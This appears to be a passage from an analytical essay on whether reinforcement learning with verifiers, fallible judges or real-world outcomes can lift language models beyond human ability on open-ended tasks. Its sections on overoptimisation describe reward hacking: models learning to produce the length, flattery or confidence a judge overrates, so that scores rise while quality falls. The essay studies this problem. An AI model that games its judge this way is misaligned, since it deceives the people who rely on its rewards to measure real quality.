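Even if RLVR only brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model's limits differ from human limits. A base model combines knowledge from many fields, and one of its 256 attempts might contain a solution nobody has written down. The same could be true of essays, but someone would have to find the best one, whereas a verifier finds correct mathematical solutions automatically.

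Whether or not RLVR adds ability, it depends on a verifier. Improving open-ended work therefore requires a judge, a measurable outcome or transfer from checkable tasks.

### Amodei's doubt about unverifiable tasks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the most confident believers in transfer, but he has some doubts. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90 per cent chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He split the remaining 10 per cent roughly evenly between disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and doubt about tasks that are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR and writing a novel. He called this doubt his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", though he was almost certain that a reliable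 path exists.

Patel replied that people become good at tasks with and without verifiable rewards, so Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested that he did not expect models to generalise. Amodei said, without giving measurements, that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, which was why he was almost sure. If he was wrong, he expected models to do all the verifiable work and much, but not all, of the rest.

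He also compared reinforcement learning with the history of pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He said reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. This argument supports training on a wide range of tasks rather than expecting mathematics alone to improve a model's novel writing. It fits the results of *Where and What to Reward?*, in which RLVR on mathematics improved scores on one chat test by less than half as much as direct training did.

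*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, largely agrees with Amodei that models can learn from verifiable tasks and then do well on others, "albeit less well". It adds that if you count the parts of a task separately, more work is verifiable than people assume.

Weak transfer alone would only delay progress, so the ceiling argument holds only if transfer stops at some point, as it does under Ord's plateau. The small training studies can't settle whether it does, because none involved a model close to the level of the best human strategists.

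### Judging can be easier than producing

Many people who couldn't write a good novel can tell a good one from a bad one. If judging is easier than producing, a person or a reward model can select work better than they could produce. Reinforcement learning would then not always need a reward independent of human ability.

The following illustration shows how much a fallible judge can help. Assume that a model writes many drafts whose true quality follows a normal distribution, and that quality and the judge's scores are jointly normal. If the judge picks the better of two random drafts with probability p, the correlation between its scores and true quality is:

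- r = sin(π(p − 1/2))

The expected quality of the highest-scoring draft is then r times the expected maximum of n standard normal values. That maximum is about 2.5 for 100 drafts. The table shows how far the chosen draft exceeds the model's average, in standard deviations of quality.

| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Correlation r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
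| 77% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Other researchers agree with TASTE's labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agrees 60 per cent of the time. If the model's drafts had the same average quality and spread as professionals' work, a judge with 77 per cent accuracy choosing from 100 drafts would pick one better than about 97 per cent of that work, while a judge with 60 per cent accuracy would pick one better than 78 per cent. Training the model on the chosen drafts would raise its average, and the process could start again.

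Several weak judges can also substitute for a good one. If m judges each have correlation r with true quality, and their errors are independent, the correlation for their average score is:

- r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r²)

Ten judges who are each 60 per cent accurate reach a combined correlation of 0.72, nearly as good as one judge who is 77 per cent accurate. But ten copies of one language model would make mostly the same mistakes, so combining them would help much less.

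These figures are optimistic because TASTE's accuracies come from pairs with a clear difference in quality, and random drafts would be harder to tell apart. The judge's task also gets harder as the model becomes more consistent, so progress would slow even if the model never learned to exploit the judge. If the spread of quality among the drafts halves while the judge's errors stay the same size, the judge that was 77 per cent accurate becomes 66 per cent accurate. Choosing from 100 drafts then improves quality by only 0.6 of the original standard deviations, down from 1.9.

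For some tasks, judging work may be nearly as hard as producing it. To judge a five-year business strategy, an investor has to predict how customers and competitors will respond, which is most of the work of devising the strategy. A joke is easier to judge because a reader can tell whether it is funny by reading it. A judge may also undervalue work that is good in an unfamiliar way, such as a novel in a new style.

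### When training exploits the judge

The illustration assumes that the judge's errors are random. Wang and colleagues, who study rubric judges, instead write a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

- score = true quality + bias + noise

A model trained on a biased judge's scores can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, such as length, flattery or confidence, though it can't learn to exploit random errors in the scores. The scores then keep rising after quality has begun to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

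Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect systematically at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and defined true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. They fitted one curve to the true score when choosing the best of n answers and another for reinforcement learning:

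- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how quickly exploitation erodes it. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

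If the judge's errors were independent normal noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer would always raise expected quality, though by less than the gain in score. Gao and colleagues point out that the observed fall in quality means such noise can't be the full explanation.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak true score, although a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Penalising departures from the starting model had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the peak. Because the "true" judge was itself a reward model, the study can't show whether a model trained this way would surpass people.

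The same rise and fall appears with recent models and rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers to a different set, HealthBench-Hard. Claude's grades peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, Claude's grades had fallen more than 21 points from their peak by step 600.

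Dropping half the criteria at random reduced the decline but barely changed the peak on the medical test (31.5 per cent). The peak matters more for the ceiling, because a developer can prevent the decline by stopping training in time but needs a better judge or better training to raise the peak.

Several methods let developers train a model further before it starts exploiting its reward. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it. It also describes SPELL, which checks changes to its verifier against questions with known answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data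 and the distance a model moves from its starting point as separate budgets, and notes that researchers had rarely studied how far a model can safely move with a given amount of data.

This evidence suggests that human ability does not set a fixed limit on what models can learn without a verifier. A model can improve on its usual performance with a fallible judge, but how much depends on how well the judge recognises better work and how soon the model learns to fool it.

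### Learning from real outcomes

Some open-ended tasks eventually produce outcomes that can serve as a reward independent of human taste or ability, such as whether a forecast comes true, a product sells, or a patient recovers. A model could in principle learn from these outcomes to outperform every human expert, just as programs learned from wins and losses to surpass people at Go.

Real-world results can arrive too slowly for training. R1-Zero's training graded about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. If each step had to wait a month for results, the training would take 867 years. When training a model to forecast, developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers are already known but were not in the model's training data. They can't do this for a business plan that nobody carried out, because it has no result to check against.

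Real outcomes are also noisy. If better medical advice raised the recovery rate from 70 to 72 per cent, a trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The outcomes of business plans could be even noisier. If a company's results had a correlation of 0.1 with the quality of its plan, it would take about 127 independent trials of each plan to rank plans as reliably as the 77 per cent judge in the illustration.

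Noise does less damage than bias if there is enough data to average it out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports a similar distinction for verifiers. Wrongly rejecting good answers tends to slow learning, while wrongly accepting bad ones in a pattern the model can exploit may leave the model stuck performing poorly or make training collapse.

Outcome data can be biased too, because it includes only what someone decided to record. Sales may rise because an advertisement misled customers, and a patient who feels better after a month may be worse off after a year. Developers could use outcomes to correct a faster judge instead of training on them directly. The judge would score millions of answers, and the outcomes would later show where it had been wrong. This would help most with medical or business advice, where outcomes eventually become known, and least with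 fiction, where sales and prizes are human judgments.

### Does a model need more control over what it explores?

Some people think the main bottleneck is control over exploration, not verification. They argue that a perfect verifier can't be essential, because humans develop literary taste and scientific judgment from feedback that is patchy and often wrong. Humans choose what to read, which problems to work on and when to change direction, then learn from the results. On this view, feedback only has to keep a person's own sense of quality roughly accurate.

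Language models have much less control over what they learn from. During pre-training, a model predicts text that other people wrote, and its predictions don't affect what it sees next. During RLVR, it can choose how to approach a problem, but developers choose the problem, so it learns to carry out projects without learning which ones are worth starting. Supporters of this argument think models need to choose their own problems and follow them through, preferably from early in training, because later training mostly refines what a model has already learned.

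In a classic experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around a chamber while a gondola carried another past the same sights. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. The Go and chess program AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions better, but it could not invent a new way to search because its programmers had fixed its search method. Human players, by contrast, can learn to think in terms of concepts such as king safety. Chain of thought gives a language model similar freedom, but the model has to learn which concepts are useful.

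Some of the evidence fits this account. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents completed the engineering but chose poor directions. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR barely changed a model's internal representations, which would make it hard for late training to produce a new outlook. Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration or too little interaction with an environment may explain why RLVR did not produce new ways of reasoning.

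But the kitten and chess examples are only analogies, and they don't show that a language model with more control would develop better taste. It would also still need good feedback. A person has less opportunity than a model to exploit patchy feedback, because people rarely make millions of attempts to please the same judge. A model that chose its own projects could learn to pick the ones its judge overrates.
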